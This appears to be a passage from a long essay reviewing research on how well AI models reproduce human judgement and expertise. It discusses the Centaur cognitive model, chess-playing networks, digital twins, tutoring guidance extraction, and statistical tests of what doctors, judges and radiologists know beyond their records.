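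Images seem to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely tied to sight, and the strength of a feature's tie to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI hasn't published. And DeepSeek-V3, which takes in only text, performed about as well as GPT-4 in a supplementary test, so better training on text may explain part of the gain.

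Researchers still dispute how much text alone contains. Ningyu Xu and colleagues conclude in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction* (2025) that human-like concepts can emerge without any experience of the world outside text. Ciaccio and Rinaldi ask in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025) how much sensory experience language already encodes, since people have always written about what they see and feel.

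Newer models do fairly well when asked directly about the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On ratings of 14 features such as colour, touch and emotion, the best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, against an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. But when asked what came to mind for abstract words like "justice", no model scored above 0.37, while people agreed with each other at over 0.9. The models listed too many related words and too few feelings. They had much of the relevant knowledge but didn't bring it up as people do, so gaps in the data can't fully explain the difference. A model may therefore overlook signs that it could identify as important if asked.

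Where the gap is in the data, people can sometimes fill it without giving the machine a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how strongly words involve each sense and part of the body. The correlation between how the model and people grouped 1,572 words by these features rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses alone improved the model's English ratings, and even its ratings of movement. Taste improved least, probably because people rated most words close to zero for taste, which left the model little to learn from. Training on questions and answers instead of ratings barely helped.

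Learning to rate words is very different from noticing that a patient has gone pale, and a model that associates "soup" with taste still can't taste it. But the model in this experiment predicted tokens both before and after the extra training, which added data about something people had felt but seldom written down. The robot results also suggest that discreteness is not itself the obstacle, since engineers can make the steps finer or choose a better encoder. Gaps in the data are harder to fix. A hospital that wants a machine to learn from the look in patients' eyes would first have to film many patients, including the few who suddenly get worse, and record what happened to them.

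## How well models trained on human behaviour reproduce human judgement

Psychology laboratories record what participants saw and what they then chose, so researchers can train a token predictor on millions of human choices and test it on people who weren't in the training data. Hospitals, by contrast, seldom record what a nurse noticed before she became worried about a patient.

### Centaur

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) gathered data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text. In one experiment, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines. The transcript explains the game, then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on. Other experiments test memory, gambling, planning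 and learning to sort things into categories.

Binz and colleagues created Centaur by fine-tuning, or further training, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, which they trained on the transcripts using next-token prediction. Only the tokens that recorded people's choices counted towards the penalty, so training rewarded the model for predicting what people did rather than the wording of the instructions.

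Centaur was tested with the same penalty, the average of −log p, so lower scores are better. This table compares Centaur with Llama before fine-tuning and with equations that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
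| A choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A penalty of 0.44 means that Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%. The figure is 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' specialised equations. No model could reach 100%, because different people make different choices in the same situation. Centaur did better than the specialised equation in every experiment but one.

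The other rows cover new cases. One changes a familiar game in which players travel to distant planets by spaceship, replacing the spaceships with magic carpets. The choice among three options resembles the slot machine games in the training data, but none of those had exactly three options. The logic questions come from a law school admission test, and Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. Fine-tuning helped there too, but it only raised the typical probability the model gave to people's answers from 15% to 19%.

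In all these tests, Centaur received a participant's real choices so far and predicted the next one. Binz and colleagues also had it play whole games by itself, which is harder because its mistakes can accumulate. In one slot machine game, it earned about as much as people do (54.1 points against 52.8) and tried uncertain options about as often. In the spaceship game, some of its simulated players repeated whatever had just been rewarded, some planned ahead, and some mixed the two, as real players do.

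This is good evidence that Centaur captures human behaviour, but only for a particular kind of judgement. The participants were volunteers in laboratory tasks, not experts, and most came from Western, educated populations. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that their method leaves out experiments that researchers can't express in natural language, so a task that depends on a look in someone's eyes would not be in the data. Like the linear models of the judge, Centaur works from cues that somebody else has noticed and written down.

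### A rule that people followed without stating it

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve an explanation of how people choose between products. Participants saw two products, each rated good or bad by four experts whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. The original study had considered three strategies people might use: adding up the ratings with more weight on reliable experts, counting the good ratings, or following the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently.

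The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing, to explain the choices in the transcripts. It proposed a rule in two steps: choose the product with more good ratings, and if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this into a formula and compared its fit with that of the other models using the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

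where k is the number of values adjusted to fit the data and $\hat{L}$ is the highest probability that the model can give to the observed choices. Lower is better. The two-step rule fitted better than any of the original strategies, but it scored 181.7, while Centaur scored 72.5. People's choices evidently contained some pattern that the rule missed.

To find a pattern in the rule's errors, the researchers examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule predicted badly. In one, product A had two good ratings and product B had three, so the rule predicted B, but the participant chose A, which the most reliable expert had favoured. In the other misses, too, participants chose the product that had fewer good ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average.

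To see how the average works, score a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. In this example, counting the good ratings gives −1 and following the best expert gives +1. If w is the weight on counting, the average is

$$w \times (-1) + (1-w) \times (+1) = 1 - 2w$$

so A wins whenever w is below one half. The blend scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and it is simple enough for anyone to read.

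The network had learned a regularity that DeepSeek-R1's explanation got wrong, and people could find it by studying where the two disagreed. So a model can capture a pattern before anyone has put it into words, and then help people do so. But Binz and colleagues arrived at the blend by looking at these same choices, so data from new participants would test it more fairly.

### Whether Centaur behaves like a person

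Most critics accept that Centaur predicts choices well in experiments like those in its training data. Some doubt that this success extends much further, which is an objection to behavioural capture.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur has not faced severe tests, meaning tests that a model would probably fail if the claims about it were false. In an earlier paper, *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues complained that researchers who compare neural networks with people often neglect such tests.

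Predicting someone's next choice may not be a severe test, because people tend to continue as they began. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) gives this worry a precise form. A transcript contains instructions (I), the things shown to the participant (S), feedback on the outcomes (F) and past choices (C). In the extreme case, the past choices already carry all the available information about the next one:

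$$C_{t+1} \perp \{I, S, F\} \mid C_{1:t}$$

Once the model has the choices up to time t, the rest of the transcript doesn't help it predict the next choice. A model could therefore score highly while ignoring the task.

To test whether Centaur takes account of the task, researchers replaced the instructions with "Please choose option A", according to Neuroscience News. Centaur kept giving the answers that suited the original task, and the researchers concluded that it relied on statistical patterns rather than on what the questions meant. However, if the participant's earlier choices were still in the prompt, they would show someone repeatedly ignoring the instruction, and a good model should predict that this would continue.

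In a clearer test, Centaur was given only a person's past choices, and it still predicted better than the psychologists' equations on two of four tasks. So a person's habits account for a good part of its success in some experiments, but four tasks are too few to say how large that part is overall.

Bowers and colleagues also report that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers change an experiment slightly or give it absurd instructions. They attribute this to the model's lack of basic human limits. For example, Centaur can use a transcript of up to about 32,000 tokens, far more than anyone can hold in mind at once. If they are right, a difference in mechanism that doesn't matter in ordinary cases can make the model behave unlike a person in unusual ones.

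Musslick (2025) judges Centaur purely by its behaviour. A good simulator of participants should reproduce the known effects in psychology and generalise to new experiments, but it needn't work the way people do. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins accurately without modelling how they fold. Musslick concludes that even by this standard, Centaur isn't yet reliable enough to stand in for participants.

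Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, point out that nobody has given people the written versions of the experiments. In a go/no-go task, for example, people must press a key quickly for some signals and hold back for others. The hard part is stopping a movement in time, which the written version doesn't require. Centaur may therefore predict what people did in the original experiment without doing the same task.

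### Whether Centaur thinks like a person

Orr and colleagues mainly attack the claim that Centaur captures the mechanisms behind human behaviour. They call it a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it proposes no mental mechanisms. A theory of the mind should also rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict that pattern if it were in the data.

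They also note that Llama has about 7,000 weights for every choice in the training data, enough to fit almost anything. That comparison is a little unfair, since Binz and colleagues trained only the added weights, about ten per choice. Testing on new participants also guards against rewarding a model that has just memorised its data.

Binz and colleagues offered some evidence about process. They used brain scans of people playing two versions of the spaceship game that weren't in Centaur's training data, one with the magic-carpet story and one with an abstract story. Centaur's internal activity as it went through the same games predicted the scans better than Llama's did. People also took longer over choices that Centaur was less certain about.

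Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues reply in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that neither result shows a shared process. A brain and a network may show related activity simply because they respond to the same events in the same game. As for timing, a network takes no longer to process a hard choice than an easy one. Centaur's uncertainty follows directly from the probabilities it gives to people's choices, so it adds no separate evidence about how the model works.

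Da Pelo and colleagues used the spaceship game to test how distinctive Centaur's behaviour is. Players choose one of two ships and then one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other ship's planet 30% of the time. A player who finds treasure after an unusual flight can repeat what worked by taking the same ship again, or plan ahead by switching to the other ship, which usually goes to that planet.

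The researchers gave a reference file about the rewards to five general-purpose language models, none of them fine-tuned on the transcripts. Llama 4 Maverick predicted people's choices best, with a penalty of 0.54, and DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with 0.58. Centaur's published score was 0.51. Centaur typically assigned a probability of 60% to the choice a person made, only two percentage points more than Llama 4 Maverick.

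This comparison is rough because Da Pelo and colleagues couldn't read the probabilities inside most of these models and had to estimate them by asking for each choice 150 times and counting the answers. By their approximate test, four of the five models fitted significantly worse than Centaur. The look-up file is a more serious problem. When the researchers removed the information about rewards on the current turn, two models fell almost to chance (0.67 and 0.69, where chance is 0.693). Real players don't know the reward before they choose, so the models may have fitted well partly by using information that people lacked.

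But their argument doesn't depend on this experiment. Two systems can produce the same answers by different means, so a good fit can't show that Centaur works as people do. Da Pelo and colleagues add that Centaur's design makes it differ from people. Its weights stay fixed during a game, whereas people learn from feedback as they play, and its memory doesn't have the limits that human memory has.

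They also count Centaur's lack of an explicit planning procedure as a difference. This difference is less certain, because a network can contain a mechanism that nobody wrote into it. To find out whether Centaur has one for planning, researchers would have to alter parts of it and see which choices change, as Davies's account of tacit knowledge suggests.

### Chess players

Chess is a better test of expertise because websites keep records of millions of games by players at every level. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained networks called Maia on games from the site Lichess. Maia predicts the move a person would make, including typical mistakes, whereas most chess programs look for the best move. Its task has the same form as next-token prediction, since the network gives a probability to each move on a fixed list.

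The researchers trained a separate network for each of several levels of chess skill. Each network was best at predicting the moves of players near its own level, and was right about half the time. Strong chess programs matched people's moves less often, even when the researchers weakened them. Weakened programs make different mistakes from those people make.

Maia predicts a move from the current position without working through future moves. Its success therefore fits the finding that much of chess skill is recognising good moves. But recognition doesn't seem to be enough to imitate strong players.

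In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained Allie, a network built like a language model, on records of chess games, including how long players thought about each move. They then let it calculate ahead, and do so more in positions where people would think for longer. Against opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average. It matched them less closely without calculating ahead, so players evidently do some work that the network alone doesn't reproduce.

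Researchers later fine-tuned Maia's networks on individual players' games. This improved predictions of each player's moves, and the resulting networks could also help identify who had played a set of games. So a model can learn a person's style, at least when it can train on thousands of that person's decisions of the same kind.

### Models of a single person

In this field, a "digital twin" is a language model given information about one person so that it can answer questions as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built a twin from every interview.

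People don't always give the same answers twice, so the researchers asked participants to repeat a standard social survey after two weeks. The AI twins matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own. Models given only basic facts such as age and sex reached about 71%, so much of the twins' accuracy reflected how similar people tend to answer.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Its digital twins were made by giving a language model information about individual people, drawn from a data set of over 2,000 people who had each answered more than 500 questions. Across 19 new studies, the twins' answers correlated with those of the people they copied at only about 0.2 on average, and the twins did just a little better than the same model without the personal information.

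A digital twin can have a low average error without capturing anything specific to the person it models. Suppose people's scores for a personality trait follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A model that predicts 3 for everybody will be off by only 0.48 on average, but its predictions contain no information about how people differ.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gave language models a person's writing and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. Many models' predictions often stayed close to the population average, or to what the model would have answered without the writing. GPT-4 did better, but only for some traits.

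A model trained on the notes of a whole hospital could agree with an exceptional nurse most of the time because she usually agrees with her colleagues. Her particular skill lies in the cases where she disagrees with them and turns out to be right, which make up a small part of the data. A fair test of whether the model preserves her judgement would score it on those cases separately.

### Learning from what tutors do

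An organisation may not need to copy a person if it can extract the skill from what experts do. Cho and colleagues tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used an existing set of online conversations with children in the first five grades of school. Each ends with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given instead.

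Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and summarised their reasoning in three steps: identify the kind of error the child made, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve. Cho and colleagues used these steps to represent the guidance that experts can put into words. They then gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced longer guidance, which usually included a first step of acknowledging the child's effort.

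In the first study, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations, then scored its own replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the extracted guidance scored 0.246 points higher on average than those based on the experts' own account, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044). The advantage disappeared when GPT-4o wrote guidance without seeing any conversations, so it came at least partly from the experts' behaviour.

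The extracted guidance beat the experts' account most clearly on caring, by 0.448 points. The difference on usefulness was 0.170 points and could have been due to chance. The format of the guidance may explain part of the result. The experts' account was a framework with long lists of options, and encouragement was just one of them. When Cho and colleagues made GPT-4o fit its guidance into three steps too, its advantage over the experts' account was no longer statistically significant. A fairer title might therefore have been limited to the claim that language models can write more usable advice than one summary of expert interviews.

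In the second study, about 450 adults with no experience of tutoring mathematics read either one set of guidance or none, and each replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies for usefulness and caring, and Cho and colleagues compared each reply with an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance | Experts' average lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.13 to 1.56 |
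| Experts' own account | 0.43 | −0.28 to 1.13 |
| Extracted from conversations | −0.09 | −0.78 to 0.61 |

The extracted guidance narrowed the gap between novices and experts by about half a point more than the experts' own account did. The remaining gap was not distinguishable from zero, but the novices may still have been worse than the experts, because the confidence interval includes an expert lead of 0.61, nearly three quarters of their lead over novices with no guidance. The interval for the experts' own account also includes zero, although novices who used that account did clearly worse than those who used the extracted guidance.

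Using a language model to do the scoring is a weakness. GPT-4o scored its own guided replies higher than the experts' replies, which may reflect a bias towards its own style. Cho and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with xAI's Grok and the whole first study with two of Anthropic's Claude models, and found similar results.

Eight experienced tutors also rated 40 of the replies without knowing how each was produced. Their ratings put the replies in a similar order to GPT-4o's (rank correlation 0.71). Agreement was strong on caring (0.79) but weaker on usefulness (0.54), which is arguably the more important part of teaching. The scores also don't measure whether the replies help children learn, because no child received them.

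To test whether the extracted guidance contained anything specific to mathematics, Cho and colleagues compared it with general tutoring advice from the websites of a college and a university. Overall scores didn't differ significantly. The extracted guidance led to more useful replies, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, but one set of general tips led to more caring ones. The guidance therefore seems to have added something about teaching mathematics, but general tutoring advice could have provided much of its advantage in tone.

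GPT-4o's guidance was unreliable with only one to three example conversations, and after a certain number, adding more didn't help. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the conversations. These results suggest that capable models extract something from experts' behaviour. But everything the expert tutors knew about the child was in a short written exchange, so the model had the same evidence as they did. The study can't show that the method would work for a nurse at a bedside, where some of the evidence isn't in writing.

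### When reasoning in words makes models worse

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before answering. This usually helps with mathematics and programming, but it might harm judgements that depend on recognition. Similarly, in some experiments, people who described a face were worse at recognising it later, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on six tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate. Models that reasoned first did clearly worse than models that answered directly on three of the tasks: recognising faces, learning categories that have exceptions, and judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar. Results on the other three were mixed.

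In the grammar task, people see strings that follow complicated rules, then judge new strings fairly well without being able to state the rules. Those who try to work out the rules often settle on a simple one that is wrong. A model that reasons in writing may do the same, because its later tokens depend on the rule it has already written down. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons first, was 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap, but asking the same model to reason first also reduced accuracy.

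The models in this study date from 2024. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to reason, and newer ones may be better at noticing when a stated rule doesn't fit the examples, so the size of the effect in 2024 is a poor guide to its size in the models of 2026. Da Pelo and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, predicted people's choices worst of the five models they tested, but this is only weak evidence about more recent models because the five differ in many other ways.

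The experiment shows that a model's written reasons can be worse than its immediate answer, much as people's reasons can misrepresent how they judge. A hospital that asks a model to justify every warning might make the warnings less accurate. It could check by running the same model on past cases with and without written reasoning, and comparing both sets of warnings with what happened to the patients.

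## What the person on the spot knows and the model is not told

Laboratory experiments like those behind Centaur give a person and a model nearly the same information about each choice. At work, the person deciding often knows something about a case that the model hasn't received. How to improve the model depends on whether an expert's advantage comes from these extra facts or from combining the same facts better. More training may improve how the model combines facts, but it can't supply a missing fact about a case, such as that the patient takes blood thinners.

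### Broken legs, real and imagined

In his 1954 book on clinicians and formulas, Meehl gave the classic example of a fact that a person knows and a formula leaves out. Suppose a formula based on a man's habits gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who has just learned that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in a record of his evenings out.

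Using this fact takes no special intuition, and "he has broken his leg" would easily fit in a prompt. Meehl worried that people too often think they have found such an exception. With Dawes and David Faust, he reported in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula make more wrong changes than right ones. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and everyone knows how a broken leg affects a person's plans for the evening. A clinician's impression that a patient is hiding something may feel just as decisive, but it is harder to check and its consequences are less certain.

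Imagined exceptions can quickly cancel out the benefit of spotting real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. An expert correctly overrules it in ten broken-leg cases, but also overrules it in 40 others because of worthless impressions. The formula was wrong in about eight of those 40, so she corrects eight predictions and spoils 32. The total falls from 800 to about 786, even though her private information about the ten cases was perfect.

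### Testing what an expert adds

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test of whether experts use information that the records leave out. Call the recorded facts X, the true outcome Y and the expert's forecast Ŷ. If the expert goes by nothing except X, then her forecast adds nothing to what someone could already work out about Y from X. In symbols,

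$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

which means that Y is independent of Ŷ once X is fixed. If the data contradict this, the expert must be using some further information, U, that bears on the outcome.

Comparing an expert's accuracy with a formula's doesn't settle whether she knows something the formula doesn't. Suppose the outcome is X + U plus random noise, and the expert notices only whether X and U are positive or negative. A formula that uses the exact value of X may forecast better than she does, even though only she has any information about U.

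The test works like this:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the expert's two forecasts if it comes up heads.
3. Work out how accurate the forecasts are after the swaps.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled forecasts do as well as the real ones.

If the expert used only X, it was a matter of luck which of two identical cases got which forecast, so swapping should help as often as it hurts. The test result is

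$$\tau = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[F(D_k) \lesssim F(D_0)\right]$$

where $D_0$ is the real data, $D_1$ to $D_K$ are the shuffled versions and F is the error rate. The bracket counts 1 if the shuffled version has fewer errors than the real data and 0 if it has more, and a coin toss settles ties. A small τ means that luck is a poor explanation of the expert's accuracy.

Suppose a doctor sees four pairs of patients. The two patients in each pair have identical records, but one turns out to need hospital treatment and the other doesn't.

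| Pair | Patient who needed treatment | Patient who didn't | Right decisions | Right decisions after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admitted | Sent home | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Admitted | Sent home | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Admitted | Sent home | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Admitted | Admitted | 1 | 1 |

The doctor got seven decisions right. Any formula based on the records, however sophisticated, has to treat both patients in a pair alike, so it gets exactly four right. But the doctor may have been lucky. Swapping the two decisions in a pair lowers the score in pairs 1, 2 and 3 and makes no difference in pair 4. The shuffled decisions therefore match the doctor's score only if the coin toss results in no swap in any of the first three pairs, which has a probability of 1/8. If ties are settled by coin toss, τ is half of that. With ten pairs like the first three, the probability would be 1/1,024.

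### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. The recorded facts were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk measure that adds points for signs such as low blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending someone home as wrong if the patient died or had to be admitted within that time. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

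| Rule | Patients admitted | Right decisions | Share of high-risk patients admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score easily beats the doctors on the share of right decisions, but the most accurate rule sends home more than a quarter of the patients who have a bad outcome, which no hospital would accept. The doctors also knew something that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number they got right in 44 pairs. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other one home. Luck alone would produce about 22 (τ < 0.001).

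The extra information may have been ordinary. Blood thinners, for example, make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them and they may not be in the patient's record, whereas a doctor can ask about them. The doctors may also have noticed that some patients looked ill in a way they couldn't have described. The test can't distinguish facts that could be typed into a computer from impressions that couldn't be put into words, because either would make the doctors' decisions more accurate than the nine inputs allow.

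The result is weaker because admitting a patient can lead to a procedure that then makes the admission look right. This is less of a problem because specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided who needed urgent treatment, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't allow for decisions that affect outcomes. The nine inputs are also a small part of what a hospital records. The test shows that no formula using only those inputs could match the doctors, but a model that was also given the nurses' notes might find the blood thinners there.

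### When few records match

Identical records soon run out. Even with only nine inputs, 2,893 of these patients fell into 669 groups with identical records, most of them containing just a handful of people. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore grouped patients whom a whole class of models can't tell apart. A group S counts as indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

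$$\left|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)\right| \le \alpha$$

Cov is the covariance, which measures whether higher predictions go with worse outcomes, and α is a small tolerance. Patients in a group may have different records, but no model in the class can make much use of the differences.

The researchers chose the class of decision trees that sort each patient using at most three yes-or-no questions about the patient's inputs and score, which gave them seven groups. Among 724 patients set aside for testing, the doctors' decisions were still correlated with outcomes within these groups. But adding the decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a reduction that could easily be due to chance.

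A doctor can have real extra knowledge and still barely improve the average. Alur and colleagues prove that using the expert's verdict in a group lowers the squared error by at least

$$4\operatorname{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha$$

compared with any model in the class. Suppose half the patients in a group are in danger, and the doctor admits 60% of them and 40% of the others. The covariance is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so if α is close to zero, the guaranteed improvement is only about 0.01. The error without the doctor would be 0.25.

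But the gain may be worth having in particular groups. The researchers simulated one policy that used the doctors' decisions in only one of the seven groups and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the high-risk patients and 53.6% of the rest, whereas the doctors admitted 77.0% of the rest. But under clinical guidelines, an automated rule should catch at least 99% of high-risk patients, so this policy would not meet the standard.

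Grouping patients this way makes a positive result harder to interpret. If two patients have identical records, no rule based on those records can separate them, so a doctor who can tell them apart must have extra information. But if the patients only look alike to a class of models, the doctor may have extra information, or she may be using the recorded facts in a way that no model in the class can. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

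One of their examples almost rules out extra information as the reason people can correct a model's mistakes. Eight leading image models and three radiologists looked for collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the models. But all eight models classed 148 patients as having the condition, and the radiologists correctly cleared some of them. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information about the patients, though their medical training may have helped.

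This advantage is smaller than it sounds. The published error rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 patients without one but missed 17 of the 106 with one. That makes 107 right answers, compared with 106 for a model that classifies every patient as having a collapsed lung. Whether the radiologist's answers are more useful depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to suspect one wrongly. A vote among five other radiologists determined which answers counted as correct, so the three radiologists may have done well partly by sharing their colleagues' habits.

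In another of the paper's examples, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. Yet the human guesses contained information that decision trees of up to five questions couldn't get from the features. The people saw the whole photograph, so a network trained on the photographs themselves might capture that information too.

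### Judges and radiologists

Extra information can also make decisions worse. American judges deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial see the defendant in court as well as the case file. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) compared New York City judges with an algorithm that used only the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

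Comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although they get similar cases. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose more of them to jail, until as many were jailed as under a strict judge. They knew enough of the remaining outcomes to compare the algorithm's choices with the strict judge's. They estimated that the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, writes in a later paper that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

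To test whether judges' impressions in court helped, the researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions from the case files. Like Goldberg's models of psychologists, it kept only the judge's usual response to the file. The model did better than the judges, which suggests that they lost more through inconsistency than they gained from seeing defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat noise, perhaps from a defendant's appearance or their own mood, as useful information.

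The bail study makes it hard to argue that a person should decide simply because she sees more, though judges may still learn something useful in court. A judge might pass the test that the emergency doctors passed and still make worse decisions overall because of what she sees, if irrelevant impressions mislead her more than relevant ones help. Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as what jail would do to a defendant's children.

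In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had professional radiologists assess patients with or without their clinical history, and with or without predictions from an AI system that hadn't seen the history. The history improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions didn't.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of what they already knew. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray makes a radiologist think the odds of disease are 4 to 1, and the AI also gives 4 to 1 because of the same shadow. If she multiplies the two, she gets 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of disease. But both estimates rest on the same evidence, so the odds are still about 4 to 1, or 80%. She can add new evidence from the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can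 learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person with AI help.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition help explain the different results. Doctors have long studied how facts in a clinical history relate to disease. A defendant's manner in a short hearing may have little to do with whether he returns to court, and the judge never finds out what the people she jailed would have done if released.

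### Which context a model can receive

Models lack much private information only because nobody has given it to them. The clinical history in the radiology study could go into a language model's prompt along with the X-ray. Current models can also take in very long documents, so a hospital could supply years of notes instead of nine numbers. Cameras and microphones can add some of what a nurse sees and hears, within the limits of the encoding.

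Language models also have an advantage over Meehl's formula, which had no place for a broken leg and so couldn't take it into account even if someone reported it. A language model accepts any fact that someone can put into a sentence, however rare, and its training text probably includes a great deal about what people with broken legs can't do. The system's designers therefore don't have to foresee the broken leg, although someone still has to notice it.

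Facts that nobody has noticed or written down are harder to supply. For example, a hospital wouldn't have known to record the unpublished signs that the neonatal nurses relied on. People also hold things back. A patient may tell only a nurse she trusts that she has stopped taking her pills, and the chief executives in Effron's story presumably didn't publish an account of their quarrel.

People are sometimes more open with a machine than with another person, though. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had an animated character on a screen interview people about their health and feelings. Participants who believed a computer controlled the character were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person controlled it. Some patients also withhold facts from human doctors because they fear being judged. But Lucas's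 participants were in a research study, and people may be more guarded with a machine if their employer or insurer will see their answers.

### Whether models ask for what is missing

A doctor who doesn't know whether a bleeding patient takes blood thinners can ask. A language model can also generate that question, but only if it detects that the fact is missing and doesn't just assume an answer.

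In *QuestBench* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school mathematics but picked the right question only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Models often failed to pick the right question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem, so noticing what is missing seems to be partly a separate skill from reasoning.

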